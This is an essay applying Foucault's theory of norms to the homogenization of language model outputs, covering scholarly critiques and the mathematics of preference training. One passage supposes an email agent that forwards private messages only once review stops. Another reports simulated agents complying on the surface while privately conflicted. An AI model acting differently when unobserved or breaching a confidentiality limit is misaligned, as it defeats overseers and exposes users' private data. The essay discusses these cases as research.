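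In discipline, trainers first decide on the best way to perform a task, such as loading a rifle. They break it into small steps, drill soldiers in each step, and separate those who can do it from those who cannot. The norm comes first, and people count as normal or abnormal according to whether they can conform to it. Foucault proposed to call this "normation".

He contrasted discipline with what he called security, in which officials manage a whole population through its statistics. Two weeks earlier he had used theft to illustrate the difference. Legislators forbid theft and fix a penalty. A disciplinary system adds surveillance beforehand and an attempt to reform the thief afterwards. Officials concerned with security ask how many thefts to expect in a town, what those thefts cost, and whether a little more theft would be cheaper than a little more repression. They then settle on an average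 they consider optimal, with a "bandwidth of the acceptable" around it.

The same thinking appears in the response to smallpox. In the eighteenth century a newborn child had about a two in three chance of catching it, and Foucault gives its mortality as 1 in 7.782. From 1720, European doctors could inoculate people by deliberately giving them a mild case to protect them from a severe one. No medical theory of the time could explain why this worked, and people justified it with arithmetic instead. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1760 that general inoculation would gain the state several thousand people, even after subtracting the children it killed.

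Older regulations against epidemics aimed to treat each patient and keep the sick away from the healthy. The people who calculated the value of inoculation considered the sick and the healthy as one population and counted cases across it. They used the counts to work out a person's risk of catching smallpox and of dying from it, by age, place and occupation. They found that the danger was greater for children under three than for older people, and greater in towns than in the country.

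Officials now had a normal rate for the whole population and one for each group within it. Preventive medicine tried to bring the worst group rates down to the general rate. Suppose smallpox kills 35 in 1,000 children under three in a town each year, and 5 in 1,000 of everyone else. If a tenth of the inhabitants are under three, the general rate is 8 in 1,000. If inoculation then brings the children's rate down to 8, the general rate falls to 5.3, and the children's rate is still above it. The officials' target therefore moves whenever they succeed, whereas a sergeant who teaches soldiers a fixed way to load a rifle has a target that stays the same.

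Foucault called this system "exactly the opposite" of discipline. Officials first plot what is normal for various groups, then derive the norm from the results. He reserved the strict sense of "normalization" for this procedure.

The contrast is a little too neat, because the officials already thought that fewer deaths were better. Nobody proposed raising the death rate of healthy adults to match the average. Foucault partly concedes this when he says that the officials took as their norm the distributions that were "more normal" than the others, "or at any rate more favorable". Canguilhem's objection that an average cannot supply a norm therefore applies here too. Officials could learn from the statistics which groups were worse off and what rate was achievable, but their wish to save lives did not come from the statistics.

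Foucault also warned against treating law, discipline and security as three successive ages. Their procedures overlap, and the dominant one changes over time. Magistrates who hanged a thief as an example were already trying to correct everyone else, and prison staff who reform a convict are partly calculating the risk that he will reoffend.

### Whether the norm is an ideal or an average

Readers of Foucault disagree about what he meant by a norm. Kelly (2019), in *What's In a Norm?*, collects Foucault's scattered remarks from 1973 to 1978 and concludes that he consistently meant a model of perfection that guides action in some area of life. Kelly distinguishes this from a rule, which forbids or requires something specific and can be followed completely. Nobody ever matches a norm exactly. Even the normal body temperature of 37°C is one that hardly anyone has, except briefly and within the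 thermometer's margin of error. Kelly argues that when doctors say a temperature is within the normal range, they have added a rule to the norm so that they can sort patients into two groups.

On this reading everyone is abnormal to some degree, so anyone in authority can find something to correct. Kelly takes the point partly from the French philosopher Stéphane Legrand, who thinks norms work mainly by labelling people abnormal and only secondarily by making them conform. Prisons are the standard example. Their declared purpose is to make offenders normal, but Foucault claimed that they mostly produce more offending.

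Kelly also reconstructs where Foucault thought the norm came from. In his 1975 lectures, Foucault compared two medieval responses to disease. Leprosy spread slowly, so towns could expel lepers and forget about them. Plague killed too fast for that, so officials shut the whole town. Foucault describes residents confined to their houses, hoisting up meat and herbs with pulleys and baskets, while guards moved through the streets. Inspectors continually checked everyone against a standard of health, rather than dividing people once into the clean and the unclean. Foucault thought this became the dominant model of political control in modern times. Kelly adds that Foucault did not claim the norm originated there. By the seventeenth century, French grammarians were promoting a standard model of the language, with no clear historical link to the plague inspectors.

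Mader (2007) argues in *Foucault and Social Measure* that Foucault's norm is statistical. She relies on a passage in the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), where Foucault writes that power over life distributes people around a norm and no longer draws a line between the sovereign's enemies and his obedient subjects. Mader takes this norm to be the mean of a bell curve. Kelly objects that Foucault's book never mentions a mean or an average, and uses the word "statistics" only once, outside the passage on norms. Foucault did not discuss statistical norms at length until 1978, and then he did so to distinguish them from his earlier subject.

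Kelly is more convincing about that passage, and the smallpox lecture doesn't depend on a bell-shaped curve either. But he goes too far when he says that Foucault never thought of norms statistically. "An average to be respected" is one of the three forms of the rule in *Discipline and Punish*. Kelly himself also explains how norms work in general by quoting a sentence Foucault wrote about security, which refers to an optimal average and a bandwidth of the acceptable. It seems safest to say that a norm is always a requirement for Foucault, and that its content sometimes comes from an average. The word "normation" is weak evidence of Foucault's considered view, since he used it only twice, both times in the same lecture.

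### How statistics make people comparable

Mader's main argument holds even if she is wrong about the bell curve. A law divides people into those who have broken it and those who have not. Once officials put conduct on a scale, the offender and the respectable citizen differ only in how lawful they are, with a threshold between them. It then seems possible for the offender to be corrected and for the citizen to slip. Mader thinks this is why Foucault describes modern power as continuous. Everyone has a place on the same scale, which runs from a bad mark at school to a prison sentence.

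Mader traces how statisticians build such a scale, using suicide as her example. They record individual suicides, add them up, divide by the population and get a rate, say 10 in 100,000. They then apply the rate to individuals as a risk, so that a person chosen at random has a 0.01% chance of suicide this year. Mader objects that this changes the subject, because the rate describes a relation between two groups, the dead and everyone who might have been among them, and no living person has that property. A statistician could answer that a risk is only a forecast for someone about whom nothing else is known, and is legitimate as such. Her point about comparison doesn't depend on the objection, though. The calculation lets strangers see where they stand relative to each other and to the mean, which they couldn't do when they knew only that some people had died.

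Mader also resists the usual advice to keep the two senses of "norm" apart. Foucault described the norm as a mixture of "prescription and constitution", and she thinks the norm's power comes from this mixture. Kelly, by contrast, reads Foucault as trying to separate the two senses to expose value judgments that pass as science.

In *Normativita života a společenská normalizace* ("The Normativity of Life and Social Normalization", 2012), the Czech philosopher Ondřej Švec suggests a way to keep both points. He observes that Canguilhem treated the equation of norm and average as a mistake and refuted it, whereas Foucault treated it as something that had happened. Institutions compare people with one another and act on the results, and proving that an average is not a norm does not stop them. Foucault criticised the effect on the people compared.

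### Flexible normalism

The German literary scholar Jürgen Link has taken the statistical side of Foucault furthest. In his chapter in *Norms, Normality and Normalization*, edited by Uecker and Göttsche (2014), he distinguishes norms from normality by when people can know them. People know a norm, meaning a rule backed by sanctions, before they act, but they can find out whether an act was normal only afterwards, when someone has collected the data and seen where the act falls on the curve. All human societies have had norms, but Link argues that normality exists only in societies that routinely gather statistics about themselves, which in practice means the modern West since the eighteenth century.

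Such a society watches its members differently from a prison guard. Link compares the East German secret police with public opinion polls. Both make people visible, but the pollster has no interest in any particular person and gives no orders. People use the published figures to guide their own behavior. They adjust their weight to tables of normal and ideal weight, match the average speed of traffic, and consider the usual age for a first child when they plan to have one late.

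Link (2013) points out that no mathematical criterion determines where on the curve normality ends. An IQ below 65 or an income of less than a dollar a day counts as abnormal because a society has drawn the boundary there. In his account, much of the history of normality concerns how these boundaries have moved as rigid regimes gave way to more permissive ones. He calls the two approaches protonormalism and flexible normalism. Protonormalism keeps the normal range narrow and strictly enforces its limits, while flexible normalism widens the range to include ways of living that once fell outside it and leaves people to manage their own position within it.

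Flexible normalism makes life easier for many people who would once have counted as deviant, but it does not stop people from being compared. Another chapter in the Uecker and Göttsche volume, by Sarah Maaß, applies the idea to the television contest *Germany's Next Topmodel*. According to Uecker's introduction, the judges constantly observe and rank the contestants, who use the rankings to work on themselves, but the show does not hold them to a particular gender norm or body shape. Maaß calls this "hypernormalism", a competitive next stage of flexible normalism.

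Link warns that the French word *normalisation* means, in about nine cases out of ten by his estimate, what English speakers call standardization, as when manufacturers agree on the size of a bolt. Kelly thinks that the confusion has misled some of Foucault's readers. Engineers know that a bolt size is arbitrary, and they impose it on metal that has no natural form. Doctors and teachers who impose a norm on people tend to believe that they have discovered the right state for a human being, and they impose it on someone who already exists and may resist. The original texts separate the two ideas less clearly. Canguilhem, as Švec reports, compared the regulation of social life to the choice of 1,435 millimetres as the standard railway gauge, and Foucault included industrial standards among his examples in 1975. Still, Kelly's distinction creates a difficulty for writers who apply Foucault to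 language models. A company that trains a model is setting a standard for a product during manufacture, so these writers have to show that the company is also doing something to people.

### Why sameness is not enough

A measure of similarity cannot show on its own that anyone is exercising normalizing power, because a population can become more alike without anyone setting a standard or correcting those who don't meet it. Canguilhem's butterflies, for example, became mostly black without anyone preferring black. Similarly, the people of a town might become more alike over twenty years because only one bakery has survived and they all eat its bread, because friends copy each other's slang, and because newcomers with other accents have stopped arriving. A survey could find the same similarity in a town where inspectors go from door to door to enforce a standard.

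A measure of variety can also miss normalizing power, because people who normalize often multiply differences. The staff of the École Militaire divided the boys into five classes with different uniforms and punishments. Eighteenth-century statisticians calculated a separate normal rate of a single disease for every age group and district. Flexible normalism allows a wide range of conduct while keeping everyone informed of their place in it. If low variety were the mark of normalizing power, the École would seem less normalizing than a school that dressed all its pupils alike and never graded them, whereas Foucault would have called the École more normalizing.

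However, homogenizing is still on Foucault's list. He says the École constantly pressed its pupils to conform to one model, "so that they might all be like one another". The smallpox campaign also aimed to bring the death rates of different groups closer together. Comparison without such pressure would not be normalizing judgment. For example, a chess federation that publishes ratings compares and ranks its players but does not ask them to play alike.

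So sameness counts as evidence, but its pattern matters more than its amount. If people are being corrected, they should move toward the standard and become more alike in the respects it covers. The boys of the École should have grown more alike in obedience but not in their taste in food. The town with one bakery has no standard to move toward, so people there resemble each other in whatever ways chance produces. An investigator who finds that variety has fallen still has to show that there is a standard and that someone is applying it.

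### A four-part test

Four conditions, taken together, separate normalizing power from mere resemblance:

1. **A standard exists.** Someone treats a model, a minimum or an average as the way things should be.
2. **Someone compares cases with it.** The comparison shows how far each case is from the standard, and usually ranks them.
3. **Someone corrects deviation.** Training, reward, penalty or treatment brings cases closer to the standard.
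4. **People come to judge themselves by it.** They know roughly where they stand, and they adjust their conduct without waiting for an order.

The first three conditions condense four of Foucault's five operations: comparing, differentiating, ranking and homogenizing. The fifth, excluding, has no condition of its own because the smallpox campaign, as he describes it, excluded nobody. The fourth condition is not one of his five operations. It comes from readers such as Švec, who holds that norms produce the desired conduct through people's self-identification and self-control, and that people who have absorbed a norm then apply it to others. Link's drivers and dieters are examples, since they consult the curve of their own accord.

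The École Militaire meets all four conditions, although the evidence for the fourth is thin. In the school's regulations, the staff describe the boys of the lower classes as hoping to rise, but they may have believed this because it flattered them. The town with one bakery meets none of the conditions. The railway gauge meets the first three, since engineers set a width, measure track against it and re-lay what is wrong. It fails the fourth because a rail cannot have a view of its own width.

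Smallpox inoculation meets the first three conditions but not the fourth, because a child under three does not measure itself against a mortality curve, though its parents might. The test is therefore stricter than Foucault was in 1978, when he used inoculation as his model of normalization in the strict sense. But without the fourth condition, a factory's quality control would also count as normalizing power over the bolts it makes.

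## The view that the narrowing is a form of normalization

Writers who connect language models with norms have different norms in mind, and they disagree about whether normalizing power acts in the text a model produces, in its training or in the people who read its answers. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) draws on Hacking and Canguilhem to separate the medical sense of "normal" from the statistical sense, and treats the statistical one as relevant to machine intelligence. Most of the critics also rely on the prescriptive sense. Only some of their arguments require outputs to be less varied, and measuring variety can't confirm or refute the others.

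### Homogenization as collapse into a default

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, gives a mathematical definition. It builds on queer theory, which studies how societies come to treat some sexualities and ways of living as normal and others as deviant. Sara Ahmed, in *Queer Phenomenology* (2006), described people as always oriented toward some objects, people and life paths and away from others. Rios-Sialer calls the force that pulls these orientations in one direction "normativity" and compares it to gravity. Queerness is divergence from that direction. (This is close to the opposite of Canguilhem's "normativity", the capacity to set new norms.)

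To apply this to a language model, an evaluator first decides which differences matter. Rios-Sialer calls each difference a "structure" and gives it a function that scores any text from 0 to 1. "The nurse is male" could be one structure, and "the couple is of the same sex" another. The default for a structure, which serves as the norm, is its expected score, the average of all possible answers' scores weighted by their probabilities. In practice the evaluator estimates this by sampling many answers to a prompt and taking their mean score.

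A text's deviance is its distance from the defaults. The evaluator takes the difference between the text's score and the default on each structure, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. Suppose the structures are "male nurse" and "female nurse", and nine in ten of a model's nurse stories are about women. The defaults are then 0.1 for "male nurse" and 0.9 for "female nurse". A story about a woman has a deviance of 0.1, a story about a man has 0.9, and the average over all the stories is 0.18. If half the stories were about men, every story would have a deviance of 0.5.

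Under this definition, homogenization has two symptoms. A few structures account for most of the texts, which lowers the effective number of structures (2 when the stories are evenly split, about 1.4 when nine in ten are about women). Individual texts also move closer to the default, so the average deviance and its variance both shrink toward zero. The second symptom is needed because the default may not match any actual text. If half of a model's answers were fully toxic and half harmless, the default toxicity would be 0.5, but no answer would have that score.

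Rios-Sialer tried the framework on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, asking for a very brief, realistic love story about a nurse. In four of the five conditions Rios-Sialer also supplied the first words of the answer. Each condition produced 201 stories. Three other models judged the nurse's sex and the kind of couple in every story, and the table gives their average verdicts.

| Opening words supplied | Male nurse | Female nurse | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
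|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| The same, plus "his partner" | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| The same, plus "her partner" | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The same, plus "their partner" | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

When no phrase about a partner was supplied, the model usually wrote about a woman, almost always called Sarah, who was in love with a man. Supplying "her partner" made the stories even more uniform. Supplying "his partner" raised the score for same-sex couples to 0.20, although "partner" fits either sex and "her partner" had no such effect. Rios-Sialer concludes that the model associates male nurses with same-sex relationships. In some stories, even the word "his" did not produce a male nurse. One introduces a man named Marcus, but the nurse is the woman he is marrying.

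(The average deviances that Rios-Sialer reports are too high for the paper's own formula. With no opening supplied, the scores allow at most about 0.24, and the paper gives 0.319. Rios-Sialer seems to have added the squares instead of averaging them, which would leave the ranking of the conditions unchanged.)

The experiment shows a strong default in one model's answers to one request, but it does not show narrowing in the strict sense because it includes no base model. This omission matters less to Rios-Sialer, who treats pretraining as the primary source of homogenization, than it would to most engineers. The written record already under-represents minorities, and models amplify its most common patterns. Alignment, the part of post-training meant to make a model safe and helpful, is a second source that partly counteracts the first. Some of the homogenization it causes is intended, such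 as driving toxicity toward zero, and some is accidental. If Rios-Sialer is right, comparing an assistant with its base model measures only the effect of alignment. An assistant could be as varied as its base model and still be homogenized compared with what people write or how they live.

The best reply to this view is that a default is only an average of what a model produces, which nobody has to require. Canguilhem's objection to deriving norms from averages applies directly. Rios-Sialer answers it with the conjecture that, because power shapes knowledge and knowledge shapes the training text, the mean, the mode and other summaries of a model's output should tend to agree. Several of these summaries correlated in the nurse experiment, but they would agree for any distribution with one tall peak, whatever produced the peak.

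The formula also gives the same result for a model that writes only about female nurses and one that writes only about male nurses. The history of nursing makes the first a social norm, and the evaluator has to bring that history to the analysis when choosing the structures. Rios-Sialer accepts that this choice is "always opinionated" and wants the affected communities to make it.

### Power over the model

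Fukui (2026) argues in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* that the power lies in alignment itself. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, borrows Foucault's idea of pastoral power, which governs people by caring for them, as a priest guides a congregation. The main example is constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Fukui likens this self-criticism to confession. The result is supposed to be a model whose compliance cannot be told apart from its character. Iatrogenesis is harm caused by a treatment, and Fukui holds that alignment causes such harm by its nature.

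The norm in this argument is prescriptive because developers write the principles. The evidence comes from 262 simulations in which groups of agents running on four commercial models interacted with one another. As the safety instructions became more elaborate, agents increasingly complied on the surface while their private monologues expressed conflict about complying. The simulations did not measure how varied the outputs were. They also changed the instructions in the prompt rather than the training, so they are weak evidence for a claim about how training forms a model's character.

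*Norms at a Price* (2026) offers an argument against the pastoral reading. Reinforcement learning acts on a model only through scores for its behaviour, so a principle enters training as a reward or penalty for particular acts. An email agent that must never disclose private messages, for example, might forward none while someone reviews its traffic, then forward a few to rescue a stalled negotiation once the review stops. Like a pupil who behaves only while the teacher is in the room, it would not have made obedience part of its character. The argument is limited, however, because many different models could receive the same scores, so good scores prove neither that a model has absorbed a principle nor that it has not.

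In a second paper with the same main title, Fukui describes alignment as a security apparatus, drawing on Foucault's account of how officials manage populations. On this reading, developers set a range of acceptable behaviour and manage the distribution of outputs within it, while risk moves to places where they aren't looking. Fukui ran 1,584 simulations in 16 languages. Giving alignment instructions to more agents in a group of ten reduced a composite measure of harmful group behaviour in English and increased it in Japanese, though the Japanese result did not hold for every model. Telling agents to act as individuals did not help much, since conformity in the groups stayed above 84%.

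The order of events counts against this reading. Foucault's smallpox officials plotted the death rates first and derived their norm from the results. A developer who instructs a model to be "helpful, harmless, and honest" has chosen the standard before measuring anything. This is closer to what Foucault called normation, a term that D'Amato (2024), in *ChatGPT*, applies to the general problem of instilling norms. The security reading would better fit a company that tracked its rate of harmful answers and decided how many it could tolerate.

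Another reading applies Foucault's ideas to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and Gilles Deleuze's to reinforcement learning. On this reading, benchmarks resemble school examinations because they rank very different systems on one scale, and some, such as the bar exam, are examinations written for people. Deleuze, a philosopher, argued that institutions that mould people were giving way to continuous adjustment, or "modulation". Reinforcement learning resembles modulation because each round of approval and disapproval shifts what the model is likely to produce.

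The norms here are test scores and raters' ideas of an acceptable answer. The comparison with examinations is apt, but ranking things by a test does not by itself amount to normalizing power, since crash tests also rank cars. The comparison with modulation makes the process sound more continuous than it is, because users' ratings after a release change the model only when the company retrains it. Power over a model also does not meet the fourth condition for normalizing power, that people come to judge themselves by the standard.

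### Power over language and its readers

In a 2026 article in *AI & Society*, Kouros argues that language models influence how people put explanations together, how they frame problems and what sounds reasonable to them. The argument rests on Foucault's concept of power/knowledge, the idea that institutions with authority also shape what counts as knowledge. RLHF matters on this account because it turns particular people's judgements of what is "helpful" or "appropriate" into a target for optimization. Judgements made at a particular time and place become a stable standard, and answers that meet it seem true even though no procedure for establishing truth produced them.

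The norm is again prescriptive, and the power acts on readers through the language they are given to think with. Kreuter supports the account of where the standard comes from in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, which treats RLHF as a form of survey design and finds that the preferences it collects are neither free-form nor pluralistic. A survey's designers influence its results through the questions and answer options, so the standard can't be attributed to the raters alone.

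One can reply to Kouros that every standard of helpfulness begins as somebody's judgement. Editors of encyclopaedias and school textbooks also turn local judgements into stable standards, and a standard's origin does not show that it is bad or that readers have adopted it. The remark about truth applies less well where training rewards a mathematics answer for being correct, because there is then a procedure for establishing truth, though a narrow one.

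In *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, Hua and Raley (2026) find a precedent in the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's account of "legitimate language". For Bourdieu, a standard language is the variety that dominant groups speak. Academies codify it and schools enforce it, until speakers of other varieties hear their own speech as deficient. Hua and Raley argue that reward models, benchmarks and system prompts (a company's standing instructions to its assistant) have taken over this authority. The preferences of a particular pool of raters become the general measure of good prose, which looks neutral because it is a number. They call this a "mathematics of normalcy".

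Hua and Raley's essay makes two claims. The first, about who judges, is that a program can calculate how improbable a sentence is but cannot determine whether it is a mistake or an invention. They write that one could at least argue with a schoolmaster, but not with a reward model. The second claim is that the range of language has shrunk. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 continued a news item about unicorns in the Andes by giving the animals four horns. When Hua and Raley gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same prompt in April 2026, it replied that unicorns are mythological.

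The unicorn comparison is weaker than it looks because GPT-2 could only continue a text, whereas an assistant answers the same words as a message. Hua and Raley also grant that current models can produce whimsy on request. The claim that nobody can appeal needs qualifying too, since people choose the rewards and can change them. Fukui notes that in 2025 OpenAI quickly reversed a change that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. Still, the company made that decision, and a writer whose dialect gets lower scores from a reward model has no comparable way to object.

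Hua and Raley also say that the discipline reaches users, who learn to write prompts in forms that work and come to see their own phrasing as naive. This would be the self-correction that normalizing power requires. As evidence, they cite the libraries of recommended prompts that Microsoft, Google and Anthropic publish. These libraries show what the companies advise, but not how users regard their own writing.

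Another argument about readers draws on Nietzsche's philosophy, in which a self has no fixed essence and forms itself by struggling with other people's ideas and values. On this argument, language models present the values that prevail in their training text to readers, who often can't see where these values come from and can't change them by arguing. Generated text then enters later training data, so old beliefs recirculate and reality grows more homogeneous. The norm is the outlook that already dominates, and readers become less able to become someone different.

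A user can argue with a chat assistant and ask it to defend the opposite view, which answers part of the objection. But any change in its answers usually lasts only for that conversation, and the next user meets the same starting assumptions.

Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, offer the most useful general reply to all these critics, although they share many of the critics' concerns. They distinguish statistical regularity from normativity. In their view, a phrase that models often produce becomes a norm only when people take it up and treat departures from it as errors, expect one another to use it, or write it into style guides and templates. They know of no systematic evidence that this has happened with machine-derived phrases. By this test, the lighthouse is common in generated stories but is not a norm, because editors do not reject stories for lacking one.

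They also concede to the critics that people choosing from a model's suggestions cannot pick a wording it never offers, so whoever controls the training and the interface limits what readers can adopt. A company can therefore have power over a community's language before any of its preferred phrases has become a norm there.

### If the outputs were varied

Some of the arguments would be unaffected if a company kept its raters, guidelines and benchmarks but found a training method that left its model's outputs as varied as human writing.

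| Argument | The norm | Where the power acts | With varied outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rios-Sialer | The model's average on chosen traits | Outputs, with harm to minorities and then everyone | Fails for those traits |
| Fukui, pastoral power | Written principles | The model | Stands |
| Fukui, security | A range of acceptable behaviour | The distribution of outputs | Stands |
| Examination and modulation | Test scores and raters' approval | The model | Stands |
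| Kouros | Judgements of what is helpful | What readers find reasonable | Stands |
| Hua and Raley | Legitimate language | Language and its users | Claim about authority stands; claim about lost range fails |
| The argument from Nietzsche | The prevailing outlook | The reader's self | Claim about one-sidedness stands; claim about homogeneity fails |

Varied outputs would not refute the argument. The security reading even expects variety, within limits. Kouros's argument would apply to a model that gave a thousand different explanations, provided that the same raters' idea of a reasonable explanation governed all of them. A follower of Nietzsche might also object to some kinds of variety. If a model gave each user stories that fitted their existing beliefs, its outputs would differ greatly between users, but no user would meet the opposition through which a self grows.

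An argument that varied outputs cannot refute also gets no support from studies of sameness. Kouros therefore needs evidence about who writes the rating guidelines and whether readers adopt the resulting standards. Hua and Raley cite experiments in which different models' creative answers cluster together, but these are relevant only to their claim about lost range. Rios-Sialer's claim is easier to refute, because anyone could sample the stories again and find that the default has weakened.

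Rios-Sialer's proposed remedy shows why more varied outputs would not settle who has the authority to decide what outputs should be like. It includes a "stray reward", which makes an answer more probable the further it lies from the default. This differs from preference training only in what is rewarded. Someone still has to choose which structures to measure, and another part of the proposal gives its highest score when all of them have equal shares, which is itself a standard for outputs. Rios-Sialer acknowledges that the same methods could suppress diversity, and that some minorities prefer not to be visible.

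Unslop, a 2026 contest, ran into a similar difficulty. As Hua and Raley recount, it offered $10,000 for the best AI-written fiction with no human editing. Entrants gave their models lists of stylistic habits to avoid, and by their own accounts the entries converged on a new style, the clean, restrained prose of a writing workshop.

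## The view that the narrowing is a side effect of how models are trained

Engineers who study the narrowing rarely mention norms or power. They attribute it to the quantity that preference training maximizes, raters' tastes, and settings that companies choose for other reasons. On this view, a model can keep writing about lighthouses without anyone having intended it. Much of the argument is mathematical and starts from what a perfectly trained model would do.

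### The target of preference training

RLHF adjusts a model to make one quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = (average reward of answers drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, treated as a distribution over answers to a prompt, and π_ref is the starting model. The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y drawn from π. It is zero only when the two models assign every answer the same probability.

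Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to find the highest-scoring answer and give it every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that plain reward maximization therefore turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. With the penalty, the model that maximizes J is

π∗(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Both parts of J are averages over answers drawn from π, so they combine into a single average of −β · log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]. The denominator equals Z · π∗(y), which gives J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π∗). Training cannot change the first term, and the KL divergence in the second is never negative, so J is largest when π and π∗ are the same.

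For any two answers Z cancels, which leaves a simple rule about their odds:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap / β)

With β at 0.1, half a point of extra reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 148.

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses it to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the exponential is never zero, so every answer the starting model could give remains possible. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula and reach the conclusion in their title. Both are right about the mathematics, but the guarantee is little use to someone who would have to ask a million times to see a second answer.

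The formula describes the result of perfect training. Companies stop training earlier, and their reward models are imperfect, so the percentages that follow show the direction and strength of the objective's effect but do not predict what a finished assistant will do.

### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what happens at this optimum when raters disagree. If a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, a well-fitted reward model sets the gap between the two scores so that exp(gap) equals p/(1 − p), the odds that a rater picks A. Putting this gap into the rule gives

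odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

A β of 0.1 therefore raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, and a β of 0.01 raises them to the hundredth. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose values between those two. DPO has the same optimum.

Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and 80% of raters prefer A. The odds in favor of A are 4 to 1, and 4 to the tenth power is 1,048,576, so the trained model gives A about 99.9999% of the time. If only 55% of raters prefer A, the odds are about 1.22 to 1. The tenth power of that is about 7.4, so the trained model still gives A 88% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model gives A for several splits.

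| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The starting odds also matter. If the starting model produced B 58 times as often as A, a 60 to 40 preference for A at β = 0.1 would only make the two equally likely. Amplification is strongest where the starting model produced both equally often.

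Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. They worry about a model that gives the majority answer 99% of the time. Under their formula, the share would be even higher, at more than 99.99%, if β is 0.1 and the four answers start out equally likely.

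The same thing happens with weak preferences. Raters may hardly care which of two synonyms a sentence uses. If they were exactly indifferent, training would not change the starting odds, but at β = 0.01 a preference of 51 to 49 is enough for one word to replace the other almost completely.

The formula treats every disagreement alike, whatever caused it. In HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference pairs that Slocum and colleagues used in their experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this is thought to be random error. When the minority has made a mistake, an engineer would want near-unanimity. A majority vote is a sensible way to settle what 17 times 6 is, but preference training uses the same procedure to name a doctor in a story, where allowing only one name makes little sense.

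### How a liking for familiar text narrows answers

Majority amplification needs raters who lean the same way. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest that raters might do so across thousands of unrelated prompts because of typicality bias, a preference for familiar text. They expect this bias because psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

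They model it by splitting the reward into two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

The first part is how good the answer really is. The second stands for familiarity, which they measure by how probable a base model finds the text, and α is the weight that raters give it. (Their equation also has a noise term, which does not affect the result.) Substituting this reward into the optimum gives π_ref(y) · exp(r_true(y)/β) · exp((α/β) · log π_ref(y)). The last factor is just π_ref(y) to the power α/β, so the powers of π_ref combine:

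π∗(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". If α is above zero, γ is above 1. Among equally good answers, the trained model then follows the starting model's distribution raised to the power γ, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones rarer. Lowering the temperature has much the same effect, but a user can raise the temperature again.

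To test whether α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 with those from the GLM 4.5 base model, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

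If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, γ is 6.7. Suppose the starting model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, as in the earlier example of effective numbers. Raising each probability to the power 6.7 and rescaling gives about 97%, 3% and 0.2%, and the effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to about 1.2.

That example illustrates the formula but does not estimate the size of the effect. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and the two are equal only for one-token answers. Consider two 200-token answers whose average log-probabilities per token differ by 0.1. Taken at face value, an α of 0.57 gives the more familiar answer 0.057 points of extra reward, which at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by 1.8. This push toward familiar answers is real and recurs on every prompt,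 but it is much weaker than the example suggests.

Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, better organized or more complete, and a base model may well assign the better-written one a higher probability. Some of the measured α could therefore reflect ordinary good judgement by the raters. Equal correctness ratings do not rule this out, although it would be surprising if such differences in quality explained all of α.

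If preference training passed on a liking for the familiar, it might show in a model's judgements as well as its writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this in two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Models from each stage of training wrote very short stories on ten prompts and judged pairs of stories written by the other family. The trained models' stories were more predictable to a base model from the other family, with surprisal per token 7% to 9% lower for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr.

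Training barely changed the models' preferences as judges. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one rose by as much as one percentage point, though with only ten prompts, they could not rule out a rise of up to about five points on the most unequal pairs. They could not rely on asking which story was more creative, because the trained judges no longer answered that question sensibly. One judge chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time.

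This is good news for companies that use AI models as raters because, at least for small models, it reduces the risk of a loop in which each generation passes a stronger preference for cliché to the next. It does not refute the typicality formula, which requires only that the reward favour familiar text during training. A model can learn to write predictably without learning to prefer predictable writing as a rater.

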